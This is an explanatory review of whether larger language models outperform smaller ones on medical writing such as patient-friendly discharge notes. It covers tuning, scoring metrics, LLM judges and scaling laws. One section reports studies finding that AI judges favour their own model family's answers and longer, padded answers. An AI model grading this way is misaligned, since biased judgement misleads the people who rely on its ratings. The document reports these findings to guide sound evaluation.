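# Do larger language models outperform smaller ones on medical tasks that mix expertise with summarisation and rewriting?

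## What is being compared: size, tuning and mixed medical tasks

When a patient goes home from hospital, a doctor writes a discharge letter to the patient's general practitioner (GP). The letter is full of abbreviations and drug names that GPs can read easily but most patients can't. Hospitals and researchers are testing whether large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text, can turn the letter into a one-page note for the patient.

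A "mixed medical task" is a writing job that combines medical knowledge, argument, summarisation and rewriting for a particular reader. Whether bigger models do these tasks better, as is usually expected, depends a good deal on which models are compared and what "bigger" means.

### One letter, four skills

The UK's standard for these documents, PRSB's *Transfer of Care* (the PRSB is the Professional Record Standards Body), has 22 sections and recommends sharing the summary with the patient as best practice. Its worked example, *eDischarge Summary Standard*, concerns an invented patient, Robert Smith, a retired electrician of 66 with high blood pressure and COPD, a lasting disease of the airways. He came in breathless, stayed one night and went home with a changed list of medicines. Mr Smith is on the copy list, so he would receive a page with "PRN" and "low-grade pyrexia" on it. A note that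 he could use might run like this:

> You spent a night in hospital because a chest infection made your lung disease, COPD, worse. Your new inhaler is Symbicort; the label may read "budesonide and formoterol", which is the same medicine. Please stop using your beclomethasone inhaler, because the new one already contains a similar steroid. Ask your surgery for an appointment in a week so your GP can check your blood pressure.

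The opening sentence is summarisation. It replaces a temperature, an X-ray, two blood tests, an oxygen reading and a day of nebulised drugs, and the skill is knowing that Mr Smith doesn't need any of those details.

Writing the Symbicort sentence requires medical knowledge. The summary's medicines list includes "Budesonide + formoterol", but the name Symbicort appears only in a comment on the old inhaler, and nothing in the document connects the two. A writer who did not know they are the same product could easily tell Mr Smith to use two new inhalers.

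The writer has to work out why he should stop the beclomethasone, because the summary has only "Stopped" and "Replaced with Symbicort", plus "Increased treatment for COPD" beside the new drug. Symbicort contains budesonide and formoterol. Budesonide and beclomethasone are both inhaled steroids, so using both would duplicate treatment, and formoterol also keeps the airways open. The last sentence of the note is rewriting, since it turns the summary's message to the GP ("please could you monitor patients BP") into one for the patient.

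The skills that mixed medical tasks require seem to fail separately, although a real sentence rarely depends on only one of them. In *What's Going On With Me*, Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025) wrote three discharge letters containing 72 points that a patient should take away. Half were plain facts (take this tablet in the morning) and half were reasons (this tablet controls your blood fats). They had GPT-4 turn each letter into a patient letter five times. Most versions covered 56 of the 72 points in full. Of the 11 points that most versions left out, nine were reasons and two were facts.

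About a quarter of GPT-4's sentences (207 of 860) contained information that was not in the discharge letter, and these included 22 of the 31 medically wrong sentences. The other nine errors were spread over more than 600 sentences. So besides leaving out arguments, the model made medical errors mostly where it added medical knowledge of its own. Three invented letters are a small basis for that conclusion, and because the study tested only one model, it cannot show whether a larger or smaller one would have failed in the same places.

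Readers also miss the reasons given in discharge letters. Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, gave the original letters and GPT-4 versions to 48 trained patient actors. The actors missed 24.3% of the points with the GPT-4 letters and 34.8% with the originals. Even with the GPT-4 letters, they could fully state 51% of the facts but only 40.2% of the reasons.

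### Models, and ways of preparing them

A model's size is usually measured in billions (B) of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The parameters of a 7B model take up about 14 gigabytes of memory at the common two bytes each.

An open model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and tune on their own computers, though often under a licence with conditions. A frontier model is one of the strongest general models of its day, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Users normally reach it through the company's servers, without access to the weights.

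In zero-shot use, the model gets an instruction but no worked examples or training on the task. In-context examples are solved cases included in the prompt. One prompt in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) introduces a practice round, gives doctors' notes as examples, and then presents the note to be summarised. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have to be included again for every new letter.

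Task tuning does change the model's weights, through further training on input and output pairs from the task itself, such as discharge letters paired with finished patient notes. For example, the template in *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024), from Australia's national science agency, has one slot for the clinical text and another for the target text. Both slots are full during training, and in use the model fills the target slot.

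Medical adaptation is further training on general medical text or exam questions, without example pairs from the task itself. Google's MedGemma models are general Gemma models adapted this way. Task tuning can follow. According to Google Research's *MedGemma*, the 4B version achieved the best results of its time on writing chest X-ray reports after further tuning. A model may have had only one of these kinds of training, and it isn't always clear which kind a paper means by "fine-tuned".

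LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing power and memory needed for tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Full tuning would adjust all of the nearly 17 million numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, while LoRA might train two narrow tables with about 131,000 numbers in total and add their product to the original. QLoRA does the same on a compressed base model, typically with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. This shrinks a 7B model from about 14 gigabytes to under 4, so it can be tuned on a single graphics card.

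### Why "larger" is not one quantity

Companies now usually don't disclose the parameter counts of their frontier models. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 (175B) but not that of GPT-4. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared two 7B open models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the company models did better overall. They are almost certainly much bigger, but outsiders cannot say by how much. Size is also not the only difference, since GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could process all of a patient's notes at once.

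A model may have two parameter counts, total and active. In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few of them for each token. Its active parameters are the ones used for a given token. MedGemma 2 26B, the larger version of Google's MedGemma 2 (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026), has 25.2B parameters in total and 3.8B active per token, according to Faisal's *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (2026).

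All the experts must be held in memory, so the total parameter count determines whether the model fits on a machine, while the active count determines how much computing each token takes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an older example, Mixtral 8x7B, which needs the memory of a 47B model and the computing of a 13B one, and rates it equal in quality to the dense 70B Llama 2. A paper could correctly list Mixtral as either 13B or 47B.

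Which count predicts quality? Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4, the family on which MedGemma 2 builds, allows a rough check. By active parameters the 26B model, at 3.8B, is smaller than its little sibling E4B, which has 4.5B "effective" parameters (8B if one includes its lookup tables, yet another way of counting). The scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, look like this:

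| Gemma 4 model | Total parameters | Used per token | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 8B with lookup tables | 4.5B | 69.4% |
| 12B | 11.95B | 11.95B | 77.2% |
| 26B A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 82.6% |
| 31B | 30.7B | 30.7B | 85.2% |

The models' ranking follows their total parameter count on nearly every test in the model card, but none of these tests is a medical writing task. Total parameter count also doesn't fully describe a model. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) kept the total and active parameter counts roughly constant while varying the number and width of the experts. The loss, which measures the model's error in predicting text, changed by up to about 1%.

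Any difference between a small model from this year and a large one from two years ago also partly reflects their age. On the same model card, the older Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6% on MMLU-Pro, just below the new E4B, which has a fraction of its parameters. Gemma 3 was run without step-by-step reasoning, which may account for much of that result.

### The four-cell comparison

Take one small model and one large one, and use each both as it comes and after task tuning. That makes four cells: small untuned, small tuned, large untuned and large tuned. A four-cell comparison tests all of them on the same cases. ("Untuned" only means that nobody has trained the model on this task. Its maker will have trained it at length to follow instructions.) With fewer cells, "large beats small" can mean quite different things:

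| Contrast | What changes | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small untuned and large untuned | Size | Does size help when nobody tunes? |
| Small tuned and large tuned | Size | Does size still help after tuning? |
| Small untuned and small tuned | Tuning | What does tuning add to a small model? |
| Large untuned and large tuned | Tuning | What does tuning add to a large model? |
| Small tuned and large untuned | Size and tuning | Which of these two products does the job better? |

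The contrast in the bottom row is the commonest in print, and it changes two things at once. Some made-up scores out of 100 show how little it reveals about size. Suppose the small model gets 40 untuned and 60 tuned, and the large one 55 untuned and 70 tuned. Size then helps by 15 points before tuning and by 10 after it. Now suppose instead that both models get 55 untuned and 60 tuned, so that size is worth nothing whatever. A paper that tests only the small tuned and the large untuned model reports the same result in both worlds: the small one wins, 60 to 55. In general,

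small tuned − large untuned = (small tuned − small untuned) − (large untuned − small untuned).

The published result equals the gain from tuning the small model minus the gain from size without tuning, so readers can't calculate either gain from that result alone.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested 12 models, from 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks that involve labelling or extracting text from hospital notes. One task was to judge whether a doctor's statement follows from a sentence in a note. Three sizes of the same general model, T5, were tuned on that task, and the larger ones did better, scoring 81.8% at 220 million parameters, 84.9% at 770 million and 86.9% at 3 billion. But models of only 345 million parameters also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the study's tasks. The small models had been trained on clinical notes and then tuned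 on each task, whereas GPT-3 was given only examples in its prompt, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. GPT-3 is long out of date and none of the tasks involved writing, but comparisons on patient notes can confuse size with tuning in the same way.

Among the combinations of model size and tuning, studies most often leave out large tuned models. Outsiders cannot tune a frontier model unless its owner sells tuning as a service, and few medical research groups have the equipment to tune a very large open model.

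### Why hospitals care which contrast it is

A comparison in which models differ in both size and tuning can be the right one for a hospital choosing between products. If a small tuned model writes better patient notes than a large untuned one, the hospital does not need to know why. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* lists the options as building a clinical model from in-house notes, tuning a public model, or prompting a company's model over the internet.

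Many hospitals cannot use the last of these because privacy law or their own rules forbid sending patient records outside, so they have to run models that fit on their own machines. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) describe this situation at Lausanne University Hospital in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*. They tested only open models of 8B to 24B parameters and did not tune them, reasoning that many health care institutions lack the computing power to do so. A hospital in this position is choosing among small untuned models, and evidence about small tuned models helps it only if it can find the means to tune.

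The restriction does not apply everywhere. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes the use of GPT-4 on patient records within the secure data environment of Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. For hospitals without such an arrangement, mixture-of-experts models reduce the computing needed per token but not the memory. One such model, MedGemma 2 26B, which Google intends for hospital servers among other places, still needs about 50 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter.

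Tuning also needs paired examples, which may be harder to find for patient notes than for other medical writing. Hospitals have years of discharge letters on file but far fewer plain-language notes to go with them. Eisinger and colleagues point out that doctors seldom have time to write them.

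## How outputs are scored, and how the score can pick the winner

Every cell of a four-cell comparison needs a score, and the scoring method can determine which model ranks higher. Many papers compare a model's output with a text that a doctor wrote for the same patient. Others have clinicians mark errors, rate outputs or choose between two versions, and a growing number use a second language model as the grader.

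### Shared words: ROUGE

The usual score in summarisation research is ROUGE, which measures how many words or short phrases the output shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines ROUGE-N, for runs of N words, as a recall:

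recall = runs shared with the reference ÷ runs in the reference

A repeated run counts only as often as it occurs in both texts. A model can push recall up just by writing more, so papers often work out precision too (the share of the output's own runs that occur in the reference) and combine the two as F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In Lausanne, Xu and colleagues used a version with a penalty for length.

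Suppose the reference is "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily". Apixaban is a blood thinner, and too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. One model writes "Start apixaban 50 mg twice daily". Five of the six words in its answer match the reference, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83. A second model writes "Take 5 mg of apixaban every morning and evening", which is correct and probably easier for a patient to follow. Its answer shares only "5", "mg" and "apixaban" with the reference, so recall is 3/6, precision is 3/9 and F1 is 0.40.

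| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start apixaban 50 mg twice daily | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 | No, ten times the dose |
| Take 5 mg of apixaban every morning and evening | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes |

The output with the overdose scores higher on every measure. ROUGE gives all words the same weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a different verb does. In a long text the drop is very small, about half a percentage point of ROUGE-1 for one wrong number in a 200-word note.

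### Meaning and readability

BERTScore is meant to give credit for paraphrase. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. The program pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities to get recall, then does the same in the other direction for precision. "Every morning and evening" should get some credit for resembling "twice daily". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, BERTScore agrees with human judgement better than ROUGE does, particularly on paraphrases. It helps less with the dose. "5" and "50" are both numbers in front of "mg", so their vectors are probably similar, and the overdose would lower the score very little.

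Readability indices ignore the reference altogether. The Flesch–Kincaid grade, a common one, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

"Stop using your old inhaler" and "Keep using your old inhaler" both get a reading grade of 5.2, though only one is right for Mr Smith, the invented patient with COPD.

### Why a tuned model can win on style

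Doctors in the same hospital tend to use the same headings, abbreviations and stock phrases, such as "discharged home in stable condition". A small model tuned on thousands of their summaries learns these habits along with whatever it learns about summarising. The test references usually come from the same hospital, so the tuned model gets ROUGE credit for reproducing these phrases. A large untuned model that states the same facts in different words gets much less credit.

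Researchers met this problem early in news summarisation. Adams's doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), described how specialised models scored higher on ROUGE, while readers clearly preferred the summaries that large models wrote zero-shot. Adams still thought hospital summaries would need specialised models, partly because privacy rules kept patient data away from the best general ones.

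*A Benchmark of Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2024) compared five models on writing the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A Llama 2 13B tuned on the task led on the automatic scores, ahead of GPT-4 with examples in its prompt. Five clinicians then rated these two models' summaries and the doctors' own for 30 cases, without knowing which was which. The study plotted the ratings but didn't give the numbers. According to *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, the plots show GPT-4 highest, with an average between 4 and 5, and the tuned Llama and the doctors lower and about level. If that is right, the automatic scores measured similarity to doctors' summaries that the clinicians rated below GPT-4's.

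Part of the trouble may be that doctors' summaries include facts missing from the notes a model is given. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) split doctors' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 single facts and found support for only 18.8% of them in the notes from the same stay. The rest may include follow-up plans, decisions made on the last day and conclusions the doctor recorded nowhere else. A model given only the notes can match those facts only by guessing, and a model tuned on the hospital's old summaries can guess better because it has been trained on what doctors there usually write.

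Dua and colleagues did not test that last step, since neither of their two main models was tuned on the task. They did find that ROUGE-L correlated more strongly with agreement on facts missing from the notes than with agreement on facts the notes contained. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.10 for the general model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.42 and 0.21 for a medically adapted 70B model. This should be less of a problem when a model writes patient notes from a finished discharge letter, because the letter already includes the doctor's last decisions.

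In an extreme case, Benzoni, Langhals and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning and abstractive summarisation for radiological reports*, tuned small summarisation models to turn a radiologist's chest X-ray findings into a one-line conclusion. About 63% of the conclusions in their training data were some form of "no acute abnormality". One model reached an early peak after six passes through the data, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.46 and a BERTScore recall of 0.80. At these early peaks the models produced only stock all-clear lines or blanks, so stopping training there would have given a model with a respectable score that never reported disease. The scores later fell, then climbed past the first peak as the models learned to report disease, so the metrics did eventually reward real progress.

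Tuning a model for the task doesn't always give it the higher score. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, an 8B system without task tuning beat a tuned Llama 8B on the word-overlap scores, while the tuned model stayed ahead on some of the scores for meaning. An automatic check in the same study flagged 288 of 4,538 doctors' summaries for possible mistakes in the number of days since the operation. When the reference summary has the wrong day, a model that gets it right loses points. On plain-language summaries of research articles, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025) found untuned models almost level with older tuned ones on most automatic scores.

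House style also has some value, though much less for patients than for GPs. A GP who reads dozens of these letters a week may well want the medicines in the same place each time, and a hospital might tune a model for that reason.

Only the tuned cells get the bonus, so it can distort a comparison of model sizes. In the made-up scores from the four-cell comparison, the small tuned model beat the large untuned one by 60 to 55. If 8 of the 60 points came from house style, the small model would be behind without them, 52 to 55. Comparing two tuned models, or two untuned ones, is safer. An easy partial remedy is to put a few of the hospital's own summaries into the large model's prompt, so that it can copy the style too.

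### Counting errors

Clinicians can also check the output against the patient's record and mark any errors. They usually separate inaccuracies (a wrong dose), hallucinations (an allergy nobody recorded) and omissions (no mention of next week's blood test). *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* used these categories to assess GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. The models could write accurate summaries but were prone to hallucinating and omitting information. On average, the errors had little potential for harm.

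A simple count of errors gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), from the London company Tortus AI, therefore classifies errors and assesses the harm they could do. It also sets out how to repeat the count each time developers change the system, so they can see whether a new prompt has made the output better or worse.

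An error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Eisinger and colleagues found that 3.6% of the sentences GPT-4 wrote were medically wrong, or about two in each patient letter. A patient would care more about the number per letter.

Scores also depend on what the checker compares the output with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counted as an invention any clinical information that the reference text neither contained nor implied. In Dua and colleagues' study, an untuned Llama 3.3 70B produced 10,417 facts, and 3,574 of them were in the patient's notes but missing from the doctor's summary. With the doctor's summary as the reference, about a third of the model's facts could count as invented although the notes supported them. Omissions have the same problem. The model left out 30,915 of the doctors' facts, but the checkers could not find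 26,705 of those in the notes.

Software can do some of the checking. Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *FActBench*, broke medical texts into single facts and tested each against the source article and then Wikipedia, once with a language model and once with a smaller program that judges whether one statement follows from another. Raters with medical training estimated the correctness of 80 of the texts. On plain-language summaries, the language model alone marked 97.6% of facts correct, compared with the raters' 88.7%. Counting a fact as correct only when both methods judged it correct gave 88.9%. This joint check scored answers that models wrote from memory far too low, at 31.3% compared with the raters' 62.7%. It also put Llama 3.1 8B and 70B almost level on plain-language summaries, at 91.5% and 92.0%. The two may be equally faithful to their sources, or the check may be too coarse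 to separate them.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch automatically, because a checker has to know what belongs in a summary, whereas it can look up the facts already there. Adams had clinicians mark errors in machine-written hospital summaries and compared the marks with several automatic scores. The scores relied heavily on how much text a summary had copied from the notes, which had almost no relation to whether it left out something important (a correlation of 0.02).

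### Ratings and preferences

Clinicians can instead rate a whole text, usually from 1 to 5, for qualities such as correctness, usefulness and readability. These ratings can capture problems that an error count misses, such as a letter that has no mistakes but is hard to follow. Averages hide rare bad cases, though. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians gave the model's notes a mean of 4.52 for correctness and the physicians' notes 4.90. Both means are high, but 13 of the 150 ratings for the model's notes were only 3 out of 5, compared with 2 of 150 for the physicians'. The model's notes scored higher than the physicians' on ROUGE-2, at 0.322 to 0.088.

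Pairwise preference is simpler. A clinician sees two texts and picks the better one. This picks up small differences and avoids the problem of raters using a numerical scale differently. But it cannot show whether either text is good enough to send, and a reader in a hurry may choose the more fluent text without spotting a wrong dose in it.

Automatic scores predict these judgements poorly. *Clinical Text Summarization*, an earlier study of tuned and prompted models, found correlations of only about 0.2 between these scores and physicians' preferences. BERTScore matched physicians' views on correctness better than ROUGE did.

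### Language models as judges

The physicians who tested one rating form for summaries of patient records needed about ten minutes per summary. An LLM judge given the same notes, summary and scoring instructions returns its ratings in seconds.

Strong judges agree with physicians fairly well. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the median scores of seven physicians on 40 summaries with the median of seven runs of each judge. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an agreement of 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect, at about five cents and 22 seconds per evaluation. Medians smooth out individual differences, so agreement with any single physician is probably lower. On a second task, listing patients' diagnoses, o3-mini's agreement was 0.710.

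Larger models make better judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.332 in the same test, and 0.560 after tuning on physicians' scores. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect of size within one model family. Gemma 3 4B's agreement with a panel of ten physicians, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.327, and Gemma 3 27B's was 0.558. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694, close to the average physician's 0.709 agreement with the other nine. These were short exam-style answers, which give a judge much less to assess than a discharge letter does. The models also rarely declined to rate an answer for lack of knowledge. Seven of the nine did so for at most 0.5% of all answers, while physicians did so for about 14% of answers to the hardest questions.

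Judges mostly favour answers from their own model family. Philipp and colleagues compared each judge's marks with those of judges from other families on the same answers, so that higher marks for better answers would not be mistaken for bias. Four of five judges marked their own answers correct more often than the other judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception was the small Qwen3-4B. Five of six comparisons within a family showed the same pattern.

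*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and real questions from doctors. Eight models each answered 620 questions, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria made no real difference, and showing the models' names reduced the effect only slightly, so the models are probably favouring answers with a familiar style or reasoning.

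How much this matters depends on how close the models are. The judges' combined rankings put Claude Opus 5 well ahead and the two Qwen models well behind, and a bonus of 1.22 places would not close those gaps. The five models in between had average ranks from 3.37 to 4.62, a spread of about 1.25 places, so relying on a single judge could easily change their order. Physicians have not finished their own review of the answers, so we don't yet know which judge agrees with them most.

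Croxford and colleagues got a different result. GPT-4o often scored its own summaries more harshly than another judge, Mixtral 8x22B, did, and its agreement with physicians did not depend on which model had written the summary. They tested only two judges, on a form with detailed scoring rules, so their result doesn't outweigh the newer studies, but it does suggest that the bias varies with the judge and the task.

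Judges also favour longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Longer answers can be better, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded 50 answers without adding facts. Three judge models still favoured the padded versions. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which adapts open models to medicine, an 8B model won 75.3% of comparisons with its own untuned starting version. When the two answers were similar in length, it won 59.5%. The second figure is rough because some of the models had few pairs that close in length, but length probably explains some of the apparent gain from tuning.

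Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A study that compares a small open model with GPT should at least not use GPT as the only judge.

### How much 20 clean letters prove

Because clinicians' time is expensive, most human checks are small. *DistillNote* (2025) tested its LLM judge against two clinicians on 18 hospital admissions and found a correlation of 0.67. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.9.

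Small samples are most misleading when they contain no errors at all. Suppose a clinician reads 20 patient letters and finds no serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes is p, the chance of 20 clean letters in a row is (1 − p) to the power of 20. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot reasonably rule out:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

The rule of three estimates the upper limit on the error rate as about 3 ÷ n after n cases with no errors. For 20 letters, that is 15%. The clinician would need about 300 error-free letters to get the limit below 1%. The rule assumes that the letters are independent, so it doesn't apply to 15 versions of the same three letters.

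Comparing two models takes even more reading. A model that makes a serious mistake in 5% of its letters has a 36% chance of making none in a sample of 20. To distinguish it from a model with a 1% rate, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, clinicians would have to read about 280 letters from each.

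## Theory: why more parameters should help, and where the help should run out

Detecting a difference between two models' errors can take hundreds of letters, so it helps to work out beforehand where the larger one should do better. Research on how models learn gives a partial answer.

### The scaling law

In training, a language model predicts the next token of a text over and over. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one formula to the average loss:

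L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E (1.69) is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, with A = 406.4. B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from limited training text, with B = 410.7. The exponents, also fitted, set how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows.

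Now compare an 8B and a 70B model trained on the same text. Only the parameter term differs:

8B: 406.4 ÷ (8 × 10^9)^0.34 ≈ 0.17

70B: 406.4 ÷ (70 × 10^9)^0.34 ≈ 0.08

The larger model's loss is about 0.09 lower. If both models had trained on 10 trillion tokens, their total losses would be about 1.96 and 1.87, so the typical probability given to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to 15.5%. Going from 70B to 700B would lower the loss by only about another 0.045.

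The 70B figure is an extrapolation, since the fitted models had at most about 16B parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the training runs used to fit it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced errors in the original fit to rounded constants and a fitting program that stopped too early. Its constants differ a good deal from the originals in the data term, but they also give about 0.17 and 0.08 for this step.

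A smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, so the effect of size is clear only when the training text is held fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing budget as Gopher, a 280B-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, to train Chinchilla, a 70B-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (Posada, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) gives this result as a reason for hospitals with ordinary computers to consider small models. Developers now train small models on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because the resulting models are cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The extra text reduces the error due to limited training data, so a small model's remaining disadvantage comes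 mostly from its parameter count.

None of this gives a score on a clinical summary, because the loss is an average over web pages, books, news and computer code and doesn't show which tokens improved. The drop of 0.09 could come from a slightly better guess at every token, or entirely from one token in 50, whose probability would then rise from 1% to about 95%. If those tokens were the names of rare drugs, the larger model would be much better at medical writing, but if they were part of computer code, the improvement would make no difference to a discharge letter.

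### Recalling a fact and copying one

A model can either recall a fact from its weights or copy it from the document in the prompt. The writer of Mr Smith's note could copy the blood pressure check from the discharge summary but had to recall what Symbicort contains. Facts about the patient himself, such as his dose, are never in the weights, however many parameters the model has.

How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on the model's size and on how often its training text mentioned the fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open 176B model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. When the researchers deleted such documents and retrained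 a 4.8B model, it did much worse on the questions that had lost many of them, so the mentions were probably the cause. On rare facts, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, hundreds of thousands of times as many as today's largest open models have.

Newer models follow the same pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Llama models got 30% of them fully right at 8B, 63% at 70B and 72% at 405B. Going from 8B to 70B lowers average loss by less than 5% but doubles the number of correct references. The frequency of the topic mattered too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43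 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The medical equivalent would be a model that is reliable on high blood pressure but unreliable on a rare metabolic disease, though the study didn't test medical facts separately.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and found that size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active ones. By that rule, MedGemma 2 26B should recall facts more like a 25B model than a 4B one. Li also found no sign that newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. However, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require a lot of reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month at constant size.

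A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured missing facts and failed recall separately. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, and 11–12% when they reasoned first. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering helps less capable models most, so it may close part of the gap between small and large models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) argues that extra reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact. Both can be true if reasoning only helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

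### Why a supplied document should narrow the gap

Kandpal and colleagues also gave their models a paragraph containing the answer. The penalty for rare facts disappeared, and accuracy was if anything higher on them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, measured both abilities in current company models, testing recall with short factual questions and copying by whether long answers kept to a supplied document:

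| Model and its cheaper sibling | Recall from weights | Keeping to a document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 63.2% and 30.7% | 74.2% and 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 55.8% and 16.0% | 69.6% and 58.3% |

The gaps between models in the same family are 32.5 and 39.8 points on recall questions, but 4.3 and 11.3 points when the models are given a document. These comparisons treat the cheaper model as the smaller one. The researchers also chose recall questions that open models had found hard, which may have widened the gap in recall.

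The sizes of open models are public. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions from the day's news. Without the article, Gemma 3 1B scored 31.1% and Gemma 3 27B scored 54.0%, while guessing would score 25%. With the article in the prompt, models above about 3B to 4B scored 90–95%, while those of 1B or less scored 55–60%. Models seem to need a minimum size to read an article well, and to gain little from being larger than that. Errors in summaries drop similarly as small models get larger. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), 64% of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries of news articles contained unsupported statements, compared with 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

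Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found much worse results. Models of 7B or less, given a passage judged to contain the answer, still failed 85–100% of the time on questions they couldn't answer alone. But Pandey's program accepted any Wikipedia passage that included the answer's words, so a passage containing "1967" might have nothing to do with the bridge that opened that year. The program also required nearly exact wording, and more lenient marking raised the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. The news test is a better guide to summarising a letter, because its articles did contain what the questions asked about. It is still easier than summarising, which requires the model to choose what to include.

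The prediction for mixed medical tasks now follows. Let r be the share of an output's facts that the model must recall. The rest it can copy. Then

gain from size = r × (gain in recall) + (1 − r) × (gain in copying)

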